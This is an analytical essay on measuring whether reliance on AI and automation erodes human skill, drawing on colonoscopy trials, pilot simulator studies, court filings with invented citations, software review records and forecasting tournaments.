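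None of these studies tests never-skilling, because even the least experienced Norwegians had done 100 colonoscopies before they had AI. Orzeszko and colleagues came closer by comparing six new doctors in Krakow, three trained with AI and three without. In each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group had an ADR of 35.5% and the others 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel.

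The researchers' interval for that difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is too narrow because it accounts for chance variation among 6,000 patients but not among the doctors, and each group had only three doctors. If new doctors' true rates typically vary by 5 points, two groups of three will often differ by 4 points even if their training makes no difference. So the result counts against a severe loss from training with AI, but it is weak evidence that such training helps.

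### The veterans' hospitals

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), the largest study of AI in colonoscopy, covers more than 334,000 procedures by 816 doctors in the US veterans' health system. The system gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023, while 97 others served as controls. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. These results don't show whether using AI erodes doctors' skill.

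The figure of 54.9% covers all procedures after the devices arrived, whether or not the doctor switched them on. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* explains that the researchers had no record of AI use for individual procedures. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. The data therefore include unassisted procedures, but nobody can identify them. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' own skill "remains undetermined".

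A record of which procedures used AI would have made a big difference. If 15% of the 35,399 procedures after installation were done without AI, about 5,300 could have been compared with earlier procedures at the same facilities. That comparison could have revealed a fall in the detection rate of about 2 percentage points, before allowing for differences between doctors. Doctors might have switched the AI off for unusual patients, which would bias the comparison, so random AI-free days like those in Poland would be better.

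Without AI, ADR at the trial's control facilities drifted by less than a point, although four small clinics could easily drift further. The veterans' facilities with AI improved on their own results from before they had the devices. At least some of the benefit of AI is therefore real, even if, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, earlier trials exaggerated it because using AI had already weakened the doctors in their control groups.

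### How many procedures and doctors it takes

Rearranging the formula for the minimum detectable change gives the number of unassisted procedures a registry needs in each period:

**Procedures per period = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here *p* is the average of the earlier and later rates, and *d* is the fall to detect. For a fall from 28% to 22%, *p* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.06, so the answer is 2 × 7.84 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820.

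| Fall in ADR | Unassisted procedures needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 28% to 22% | 820 |
| 28% to 25% | 3,400 |
| 28% to 26% | 7,700 |
| 28% to 27% | 31,300 |

These numbers assume that every procedure is independent, which is too optimistic. A doctor's detection rate can drift for reasons such as a new clinic, tiredness or a different mix of patients, and this affects all of that doctor's procedures. The drift averages out only with more doctors, not with more procedures by the same doctor.

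Suppose that doctors' true detection rates drift up or down between the two periods with a standard deviation of 5 points. The results of the six experienced Norwegian doctors suggest a figure of about that size, but six doctors are too few to establish it. With 19 doctors, the drift alone adds a standard error of 5 ÷ √19, or 1.1 points, so a registry could reliably detect only a fall of 3.2 points or more, however many procedures it recorded. To detect a fall of 1 point, it would need at least 200 doctors. A realistic design would have about 400 doctors, each doing 150 unassisted procedures per period. That makes 60,000 procedures per period, nearly twice the number in the last row of the table.

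No single clinic does enough colonoscopies for this, but the national system of veterans' facilities does about 240,000 a year. If doctors did a quarter of them without AI, one year would supply the 60,000 needed.

A registry that already separated procedures with and without AI could report within months. The published studies took longer. The Polish paper appeared in August 2025, more than three years after the last procedures in March 2022, and the Norwegian results came out a year after the trial ended. Most of that time was spent collecting, analysing and publishing the data.

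### How the measure can stop working

The most immediate threat is that unassisted procedures disappear. Largely because of the trial's results, the veterans' health system decided to buy AI devices for all its facilities, which include about 155 endoscopy units, so there will soon be no control group to show what doctors do without AI. If doctors then use AI every time, the overall ADR could stay high for years while their own ability declines. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a similar worry from the editorial published with the trial, that AI could hide trainees' weaknesses until it is taken away.

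Doctors will always do a few colonoscopies without AI, because equipment fails and some doctors dislike the AI. But these procedures are a poor sample for tracking skill. If doctors leave the AI off mainly for quick or difficult cases, the detection rate without AI will change whenever they change which cases they use it for, even if their skill stays the same.

AI also changes what a given ADR means. A patient with one 2-millimetre adenoma counts the same as a patient with one 20-millimetre adenoma, and AI mainly adds small ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with an adenoma of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. In the more recent *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the extra adenomas were again mostly tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced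 ones with AI as without.

A high ADR used to be a sign of careful inspection, which also protects patients from clinically important growths. A doctor whose rate rises because software points out tiny spots on the screen has not necessarily become more careful. Henry and East warn that such increases may weaken the link between ADR and later cancer, and that they make it possible to game the figures. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, finds no randomised trial in which AI has reduced bowel cancer or deaths from it.

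Henry and East also argue that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths. In the Japanese data, high-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 4.6% of findings without AI and 3.0% with it. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. But the counts in Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* imply that these are percentages of the growths found, not of the patients. AI found many more small growths, which makes the serious ones a smaller share even if their number stays the same.

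Doctors found about the same number of high-grade adenomas without AI (79) as with it (72), in equally large groups of patients. The gap in cancers, 31 against 16, is harder to dismiss. Okumura replies that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough for a doctor to see without AI, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching didn't account for. That is plausible, but it also shows how misleading a comparison can be when a study doesn't assign patients at random.

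The weaker link also makes unassisted rates harder to interpret. Doctors who have learned from AI to look for tiny growths might keep a high ADR without it while missing more of the large, flat ones. Or their ADR might fall only because they now ignore tiny growths, with little harm to patients. Registries could distinguish these cases by reporting larger or advanced adenomas separately, but these are rarer. A registry needs about 1,100 procedures per period to detect a one-fifth fall from a starting rate of 25%, and about 6,700 if the starting rate is 5%. Cancers that appear after a colonoscopy would be the most direct measure of harm, but they are much rarer still and take years to develop.

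### What the European endoscopy society asks hospitals to monitor

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy asked hospitals to track the quality measures that relate to each AI system's purpose, such as ADR, "before, during, and after" they introduce it. In the vote on this advice, 92% of the experts agreed. The recommendation appears in Mori, Kopylov and colleagues' *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. Yuichi Mori, who led the work, is also an author of the Polish and Norwegian studies.

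The document gives the risk of deskilling as one reason for monitoring. It says hospitals may consider withdrawing an AI system if they see unwanted effects, and might need a period without AI, a "washout", to judge fairly how it affects doctors' abilities. These are expert opinions, since the society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally.

The recommendation would produce the baseline that most hospitals lack, but it omits details needed to detect a decline in skill. It doesn't require separate reporting of procedures with and without AI or set a minimum number of unassisted procedures, so a hospital could follow it fully and still not learn how well its doctors perform without AI. It also doesn't specify how large a fall should cause concern.

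Van de Sande and colleagues propose auditing performance with and without AI as two separate indicators. To do this, a registry would need a yes-or-no field showing whether AI was on, which the machine could fill in automatically, and enough procedures done without AI to calculate a meaningful rate. A hospital that hasn't yet installed AI can still record its doctors' baseline detection rates, but it can't recover that baseline once they have started using AI.

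## Accident, malpractice and court records

Colonoscopy registries record every procedure, including the ones where nothing went wrong. Most other fields keep systematic records only of failures, such as plane crashes, lawsuits and fake citations in court. A mistake usually reaches these records only after people, machines and safeguards have all failed to stop it, so the number of recorded failures can fall even while people's unassisted skill declines.

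In one simulator study, almost all the airline pilots made significant errors when navigating without automation. Yet the worldwide rate of fatal jet accidents fell by 60% from one decade to the next. Some accident, malpractice and court records could reveal skill erosion if they included whether automation was on or had failed, but crashes and lawsuits are too rare for this to help much.

### How safety can improve while skill declines

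Suppose an autopilot unexpectedly hands control back to the pilots on one flight in 10,000, and pilots mishandle one handover in 100. The result is one accident per million flights. The airline then buys a better autopilot that hands over only once in 40,000 flights. Pilots now get less practice and mishandle one handover in 50.

An airline's new autopilot could halve the accident rate, to one per two million flights, even if pilots became twice as likely to fail when they had to take over. Passengers would be safer, so the airline would be right to buy it. But anyone who judged the pilots by the accident rate would wrongly conclude that they had improved.

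### What US auditors found about manual flying

Since at least the 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, has studied how pilots work with automation. In January 2013 it urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Later that year, a government-industry working group reported that weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills had led to more manual handling errors.

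The transport department's inspector general then examined nine randomly chosen airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The report says FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Only two of the nine had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend practising manual flying.

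Official tests of pilots' proficiency revealed little more, because the rules allowed some automation. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of a mistake while being graded.

The audit also describes a 2010 study by Michael Gillen, in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew by hand using only basic instruments. They needed 4 points out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard, but their averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, so pilots' own reports are a poor substitute for a test.

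The FAA replied that a new rule would require more manual flying in training, including hand-flown departures and arrivals that examiners would test pilots on. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The agency rejected basing training on metrics of how well pilots monitor the automation.

### Hand-flying and mental skills

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested the physical and mental parts of flying separately. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours at a NASA simulator.

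The pilots had mostly kept their physical skills. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on. They missed 11 when flying by hand with on-screen guidance and 7 without the guidance. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised without any of these aids.

The mental skills were much weaker. Without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out each next step, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three went below the minimum altitude.

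The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them:

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

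Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. They found it much easier to notice a fault than to respond to it safely.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill any of them had lost. The case for deskilling is strongest for navigation, because all 16 pilots had trained extensively with the older equipment and none still practised with it. The case is weaker for diagnosing faults, because nobody knows how well these pilots diagnosed them earlier in their careers. Pilots who said they sometimes practised diagnosing faults in refresher training did no better at it than the others.

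Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

The simulated flights also lacked protections that real flights have. The copilot was a member of the research team who had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. On a real flight, a copilot or a working warning system would probably catch most such errors, and errors caught this way would not appear in accident statistics.

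### What the accident rate shows

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares 2006–15 with 2016–25. Accidents per departure fell by 35% and the number of fatal accidents fell by 60%, while departures rose by 22%. Much larger improvements came earlier. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a fall from more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969, long before modern cockpit computers.

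Better aircraft explain part of the recent improvement. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation of jets, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Computers on the newest jets stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, such as a maximum bank angle, which can prevent an accident without making the pilot more skilful.

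Organisations also count accidents differently. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, four of them involving propeller aircraft. Boeing and Airbus each count only three, all involving jets. Both leave out the Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established its cause.

Many accidents have little to do with flying skill. The 36 that Boeing lists for 2025 include encounters with hail, lightning and swans, and a ground vehicle hitting a parked aircraft. Ten were tail strikes, in which the tail scrapes the runway on landing. These are more informative about skill, because pilots still make most landings by hand.

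Loss of control in flight is another category closely related to manual skill. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes no such accidents that year. But if the usual number were two a year, about one year in seven would have none by chance alone.

### Why rare events reveal so little

If accidents happen independently, the number in a period varies by chance with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. Suppose there are N accidents in one period and, after a 20% rise, 1.2N in the next, with the same number of flights in each. The standard error of the change is √(N + 1.2N), or √(2.2N). For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, 0.2N must equal 2.8 times that standard error, which gives:

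**N = 2.8² × 2.2 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 430**

A safety agency would therefore need data covering about 430 accidents before the rise and an equally long period after it. At ten accidents a year, each period would last 43 years.

| Event | Number per year | Years needed in each period to detect a 20% rise | Smallest rise detectable between two decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal jet accidents | 3.1 | About 140 | 85% |
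| Tail strikes, at the 2025 level | 10 | 43 | 44% |
| All jet accidents | 31 | 14 | 24% |
| A more common deviation | 1,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The first and third rows use Boeing's totals for 2016–25, and the last is an invented figure for comparison.

Even enough data to detect a change in the accident rate would not show what caused it. If weaker skills had raised the fatal accident rate by 20% while other improvements cut it by 60%, the rate would have fallen by 52% overall. Nobody could tell from that figure that the rate would have fallen by 60% if skills had not weakened. A loss of manual skill would also affect only some accidents. If it affected a fifth of them, the number of those accidents would have to double to raise the total by 20%.

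### Flight data and simulator checks

Airlines can study much more common events. Airliners continuously record their speed, height and control settings, and monitoring programmes search these data for deviations such as fast approaches and hard landings. The recordings also show when the autopilot was on, so an airline could track deviations on hand-flown approaches over several years. This would measure something close to unassisted performance.

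The main difficulty is that pilots choose when to fly by hand, just as doctors choose when to switch off AI. One airline in the inspector general's audit told its pilots to fly by hand only in low-threat conditions. Comparing landing approaches in similar weather at the same airports would remove some of the resulting bias.

In regular simulator checks, the examiner sets the conditions and can switch off the automation, so the checks cover even pilots who never choose to fly by hand. But most experienced pilots pass, so airlines would need to record scores as well as passes to detect a decline in skill. The checks would also need to include unexpected faults, because a 2013 NASA study cited in the audit suggests that pilots' responses to predictable training exercises may not carry over to real flights.

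### Malpractice claims and diagnostic errors

Medicine has no equivalent of the flight recorder for most of what doctors do. Its best-known record of failure is the malpractice claim. In a 2006 review of 1,452 closed claims in the United States, David Studdert and colleagues found that cases ended an average of five years after the injury. At that pace, mistakes from 2026 would mostly appear in claims that close around 2031.

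Malpractice claims also depend on which patients decide to sue. Russell Localio and colleagues studied patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and estimated that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence filed a claim. Most of the claims they traced came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury.

Suppose a group of hospitals makes 1,000 harmful diagnostic errors a year and 2% of them lead to claims. If errors rise by 20%, claims rise from 20 to 24 a year. By the calculation above, the hospitals would need more than 21 years of data both before and after the increase to detect it. If the share of injured patients who sue also fell from 2% to 1.7%, claims would stay at about 20 a year, hiding the rise in errors.

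AI could change that share too. Patients who ask a chatbot to explain their medical records may find mistakes they would otherwise have missed, so claims could rise without any change in doctors' skill.

Counting diagnostic errors directly would be better, but hospitals rarely do it. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never learn of the mistake, especially if another hospital makes the correct diagnosis. In 2015 the US National Academies estimated that about 5% of American adults who use outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. That figure came from research studies because no routine national count existed.

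Hospitals can count errors by having specialists re-examine a random sample of old cases, but the counts are comparable over time only if the method stays the same. A hospital that starts using AI to reread old scans will find more missed tumours even if its doctors read scans just as well as before.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the best-known count of professional carelessness with AI. His database lists court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

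Most of these cases provide no evidence about lawyers' skills. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database includes cases where a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. Charlotin explains that it doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

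The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

**Recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those the filer misses × share of the rest the court catches and writes about**

Only the share of invented citations that filers miss reflects how well people check. Suppose people write 10,000 filings with AI, 5% contain an invented citation, filers miss 20% of these, and courts catch half of those missed. The database gains 50 cases. If AI then invents citations half as often, but filers become careless and miss 30%, the database gains only about 38 cases, even though people are checking less well.

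The recorded numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline. The evidence on the tools is mixed. In an experiment in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher share than earlier models. Newer models also produced more citations per document. But GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, so the experiment doesn't rule out later improvement.

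Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The figures for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases since then. If the third-quarter figure grows by a third, as the earlier total did, it will reach about 500 and the decline may disappear.

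A fake citation is also a poor sign of lost legal skill, because any lawyer can look up a case. Filing one shows misplaced trust or haste, which is at most a failure of judgment about when to check. Lawyers need more expertise to catch the subtler mistakes that Hicks describes, such as conceding a point unnecessarily, dropping a strong argument or relying on a decision that a higher court has set aside. A brief with these mistakes still cites real cases, so a lawyer who can no longer spot such mistakes would probably never appear in the database.

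### Software changes that someone has to undo

Software companies keep unusually complete records of their work, including which changes developers later reverse. A rise in these "reverts" could mean that developers are letting more mistakes through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow 802 developers at a company that set out to double their output with AI.

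The average number of proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the quality of the company's software, but it doesn't show what the developers could do alone. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of changes as written by AI, so the revert rate measured the combined performance of developers, AI and automated reviewers.

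People were also checking less of the code:

| Share of changes with | Before or early in the rollout | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. Someone also has to notice a problem before reversing a change, so a faulty change that nobody examines may stay in place for years. If a developer fixes the fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, the revert count does not rise.

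The number of comments reviewers leave may be a better sign of how closely people read code than the number of reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines have roughly halved since early 2024. Comments also fell on changes with no detectable use of AI, but people still reviewed about 80% of those, so a count of reviews would not have shown this decline.

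Reviewers may also leave fewer comments because the code has improved or because automated reviewers now catch the trivial mistakes first, rather than because they have lost skill. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes attracted about 9% more human comments than otherwise similar changes. To find out whether reviewers are missing more errors, a company could plant known errors in a sample of changes, then count how many the reviewers catch without AI and how many false alarms they raise.

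### What a record of AI use would add

If each record noted whether AI was in use or had failed, some of these sources could reveal skill erosion:

| Record | Could it reveal erosion? |
|---|---|
| Fatal air accidents | No, there are too few |
| Flight data | Yes, for hand-flown approaches in similar conditions |
| Simulator checks | Yes, if examiners switch off the automation and record scores |
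| Malpractice claims | Hardly, because they are late and depend on who sues |
| Diagnostic errors | Yes, if hospitals review random samples that include cases handled without AI |
| Invented citations | Only a decline in checking, and only from a random sample of filings |
| Software reverts | Possibly, if enough developers still work without AI |

The last condition is already hard to meet. After the company in the software study got access to a new model in February 2026, only 36 developers in the analysis were still working without AI. Outages of the AI tools could provide another comparison, but developers may wait for the tools to come back.

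Records of automation failures should include the cases where people coped. A list of accidents after autopilot failures cannot show whether pilots are getting worse, because it leaves out the failures they handled well. Suppose an airline logs every time the autopilot unexpectedly hands control to the pilots, and finds that they stray from their assigned altitude or speed in 25% of these handovers. The airline would need about 1,250 handovers in each period to detect a rise to 30%, but none would have to end in an accident.

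## Track records of expert forecasters

Forecasts with stated probabilities are the nearest existing measure of judgment, because they record how sure people were and can be checked against later events. Accident and court records don't show how sure people were when they made a mistake.

Three long series of expert forecasts cover the weather, the economy and world events, but none can yet show whether AI is eroding forecasters' judgment. Official weather forecasters always work with computer guidance, economic forecasts cover too few independent events, and scores from tournaments on world events don't show who used AI. Growing similarity between forecasts could be an earlier sign of reliance on AI, because analysts can measure it before anyone knows the outcome.

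### The Brier score, calibration and resolution

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure of accuracy in 1950. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

**Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²**

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score has three parts:

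**Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty**

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. To calculate it, analysts group the forecasts by stated probability and average the squared gap between each group's actual frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency, so the forecaster can't change it. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

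Suppose a forecaster judges 100 events a year, of which 50 happen:

| | Says 80% or 60% | Says 20% or 40% | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relying on AI | 80% for 50 events, and 40 happen | 20% for 50 events, and 10 happen | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Loses resolution and becomes less confident | 60% for 50 events, and 30 happen | 40% for 50 events, and 20 happen | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
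| Loses resolution but stays as confident | 80% for 50 events, and 30 happen | 20% for 50 events, and 20 happen | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The forecaster in the second row has lost most of the ability to tell which events will happen (resolution) but is still perfectly calibrated, so an analyst who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong. The third forecaster has lost just as much resolution without noticing and still makes confident forecasts, which is worse for anyone who acts on them.

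Well-calibrated forecasters can still differ in accuracy. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, found in late 2024 that its professional forecasters and the best AI system were both well calibrated. But the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't.

With 100 independent events in each period, the minimum detectable change in the Brier score is about 0.07, so even the severe loss in the second row would only just be detectable. If the forecaster slipped from saying 80% and 20% to saying 75% and 25%, and stayed calibrated, detecting the change would take about 1,100 events in each period. Adding forecasters on the same questions helps less than adding questions, because a surprising event worsens most of their scores at once.

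### Weather forecasts and computer guidance

Weather services learn within days whether a forecast was right. They also keep the computer guidance their forecasters saw, so analysts can calculate how much the forecasters improved on it.

In 1977 Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist at the US National Weather Service, warned that forecasters' own contribution was disappearing. In a passage quoted in *Chuck Doswell comments* (2011), he wrote that forecasters were working "more as communicators and less as meteorologists", and that they could come to work, accept the computer's forecast and put it into words. Snellman called this slowly spreading practice "meteorological cancer" and expected it to undo the gains computers had brought.

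The gains continued because the computer guidance kept improving. It is harder to tell whether forecasters lost skill. In 2005 the meteorologists Jeff Baars and Clifford Mass compared official forecasts with automated ones at about 30 places in the United States. A simple average of several automated forecasts was generally at least as good as the official forecast. Human forecasters did best at short range and when temperatures were far from normal. In Canada, Purcell recalls that meteorologists at a Prairie forecasting office usually made the automated forecast worse when they overrode it, but this evidence is anecdotal.

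Forecasters' improvement on computer guidance can shrink without any loss of skill, because better guidance leaves them less to correct. Suppose the guidance misses a storm's position by 100 km on average and the official forecast misses by 90 km. Twenty years later, both miss by 50 km. The forecasters' improvement has fallen from 10% to zero, but they may be as capable as before. The official error wouldn't reveal a loss of skill either, because it has fallen by almost half over the same period.

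Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center issue official predictions of each storm's track, and the centre later compares them with every model's. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's AI model was the most accurate, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The official forecast came second and a bias-corrected blend of older models third. In the eastern Pacific, the AI model beat the official forecast two to five days ahead, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*.

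The model's lead continued in 2026. Through 6 September, its track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

These results show that the computer improved, but they are no evidence that the forecasters got worse. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The centre's forecasters could also consult the AI model, so if anything they relied on it too little. Their caution was reasonable with a new tool, whereas Snellman feared that forecasters would rely on computers too much.

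Hurricane records let analysts account for how hard each season's storms were to predict, which is difficult with most other forecasting data. Analysts compare every official forecast with a deliberately simple one, based on the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms. If the simple forecast does badly one year, the storms were hard to predict, and analysts can judge whether the official forecasts did worse than that difficulty would explain.

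The same archives could show how well forecasters use their own judgment. Analysts could count how often the official track departs from the best guidance and how often the departure helps. If departures become rarer but help more often, forecasters are probably choosing well when to depart. If they instead help less often, forecasters' judgment may be getting worse, although the errors left in better guidance may also be harder for anyone to spot. Analysts would need several seasons of data to tell, because successive forecasts for one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction.

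### Economic forecasts

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected predictions from US economists every quarter since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990 and now typically receives answers from 30 to 40 people. They state the probability that the economy will shrink in each of the coming quarters and assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation. The bank publishes individual answers under code numbers, so researchers can follow the same forecaster for years.

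The forecasts appear within weeks, but checking them takes longer because statisticians revise growth figures for years. How accurate a forecast looks can depend on which version of the figure analysts use.

Even with final figures, the record contains few events to learn from. The economists Kajal Lahiri and J. George Wang found that the panel's probabilities of a shrinking economy were useful for the current and next quarter but had little or no skill at the longest ranges. A forecaster who can't tell recessions from growth a year ahead has no such ability to lose, so only the short-range forecasts could reveal erosion.

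If errors in growth forecasts follow a bell curve and their typical size rises by 20%, analysts would need about 236 quarters of data (59 years) from before the change and as many from after it to detect it reliably. With four years on each side, the typical error would have to double for them to detect it. Asking more economists would barely help, since they all forecast the same economy. The errors caused by a single shock such as the pandemic, when US output fell at an annual rate of about 30% in one quarter, can outweigh years of ordinary errors.

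The survey has never measured unaided judgment either. When the Philadelphia Fed asked panellists about their methods in 2009, most said they combined a mathematical model with their own adjustments. A panellist who now asks a chatbot to suggest those adjustments keeps the same code number, so the data don't show the change. Panellists also come and go, so a change in the average may reflect a change in who answered. Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing only people who took part in both periods, but this leaves even fewer forecasters.

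### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments cover elections, wars, prices and many other topics, so they produce many more outcomes than the economic survey. Forecasters who are accurate one year also tend to be accurate the next. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that began in 2011, identified the top 2% of its participants as "superforecasters". In the project, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

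This stability makes it worthwhile to follow individuals. Suppose that heavy users of AI lose 0.2 standard deviations of accuracy relative to light users from one year to the next. With a correlation of 0.65, a study would need about 270 people in each group to detect this if it tested the same people twice, but about 780 in each group each year if it tested different people.

Metaculus has the best recent series of comparisons between people and AI. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same for the ten best AI systems (bots), and compares the two teams on the same questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower, for example 66% instead of 80%.

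| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is small enough to be due to chance. Better bots are the obvious reason for the small lead, but the score would also have moved towards zero if the professionals had got worse, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

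It is also too imprecise to reveal a modest decline. Wilson's p-value for the change between the last two seasons implies a standard error of about 3.6 points and a minimum detectable change of about 10 points. Even if the bots' performance had not changed, the probability that professionals assigned to what actually happened would have had to fall from 80% to 72% for the decline to be reliably detectable.

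Some other tournament scores measure only relative performance. To allow for hard questions, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* uses peer scores, which compare each participant with all the others and add up to zero on each question. If everyone's judgment declined equally, nobody's peer score would change.

Analysts therefore need a fixed benchmark, like the simple forecast for hurricanes. One option is to keep running an old bot on new questions. If it does as well as before while people do worse, the questions have probably not become harder. But unless the bot can search the news, its information becomes more outdated over time, which may lower its scores.

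The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has another possible baseline. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current AI systems with superforecasters whose predictions it last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection to this comparison between people and AI is fair.

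An old round of forecasts is useful as a baseline for detecting erosion. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026. If the same people answered similar questions without AI and under the same conditions, comparing the two rounds would be a rare before-and-after test of expert judgment. If they worked in teams or with AI the second time, the comparison would not show whether their own judgment had changed.

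### Hidden AI use

Tournament records are becoming harder to use as a measure of human skill, since a person's rank can now fall just because more bots have entered. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026.

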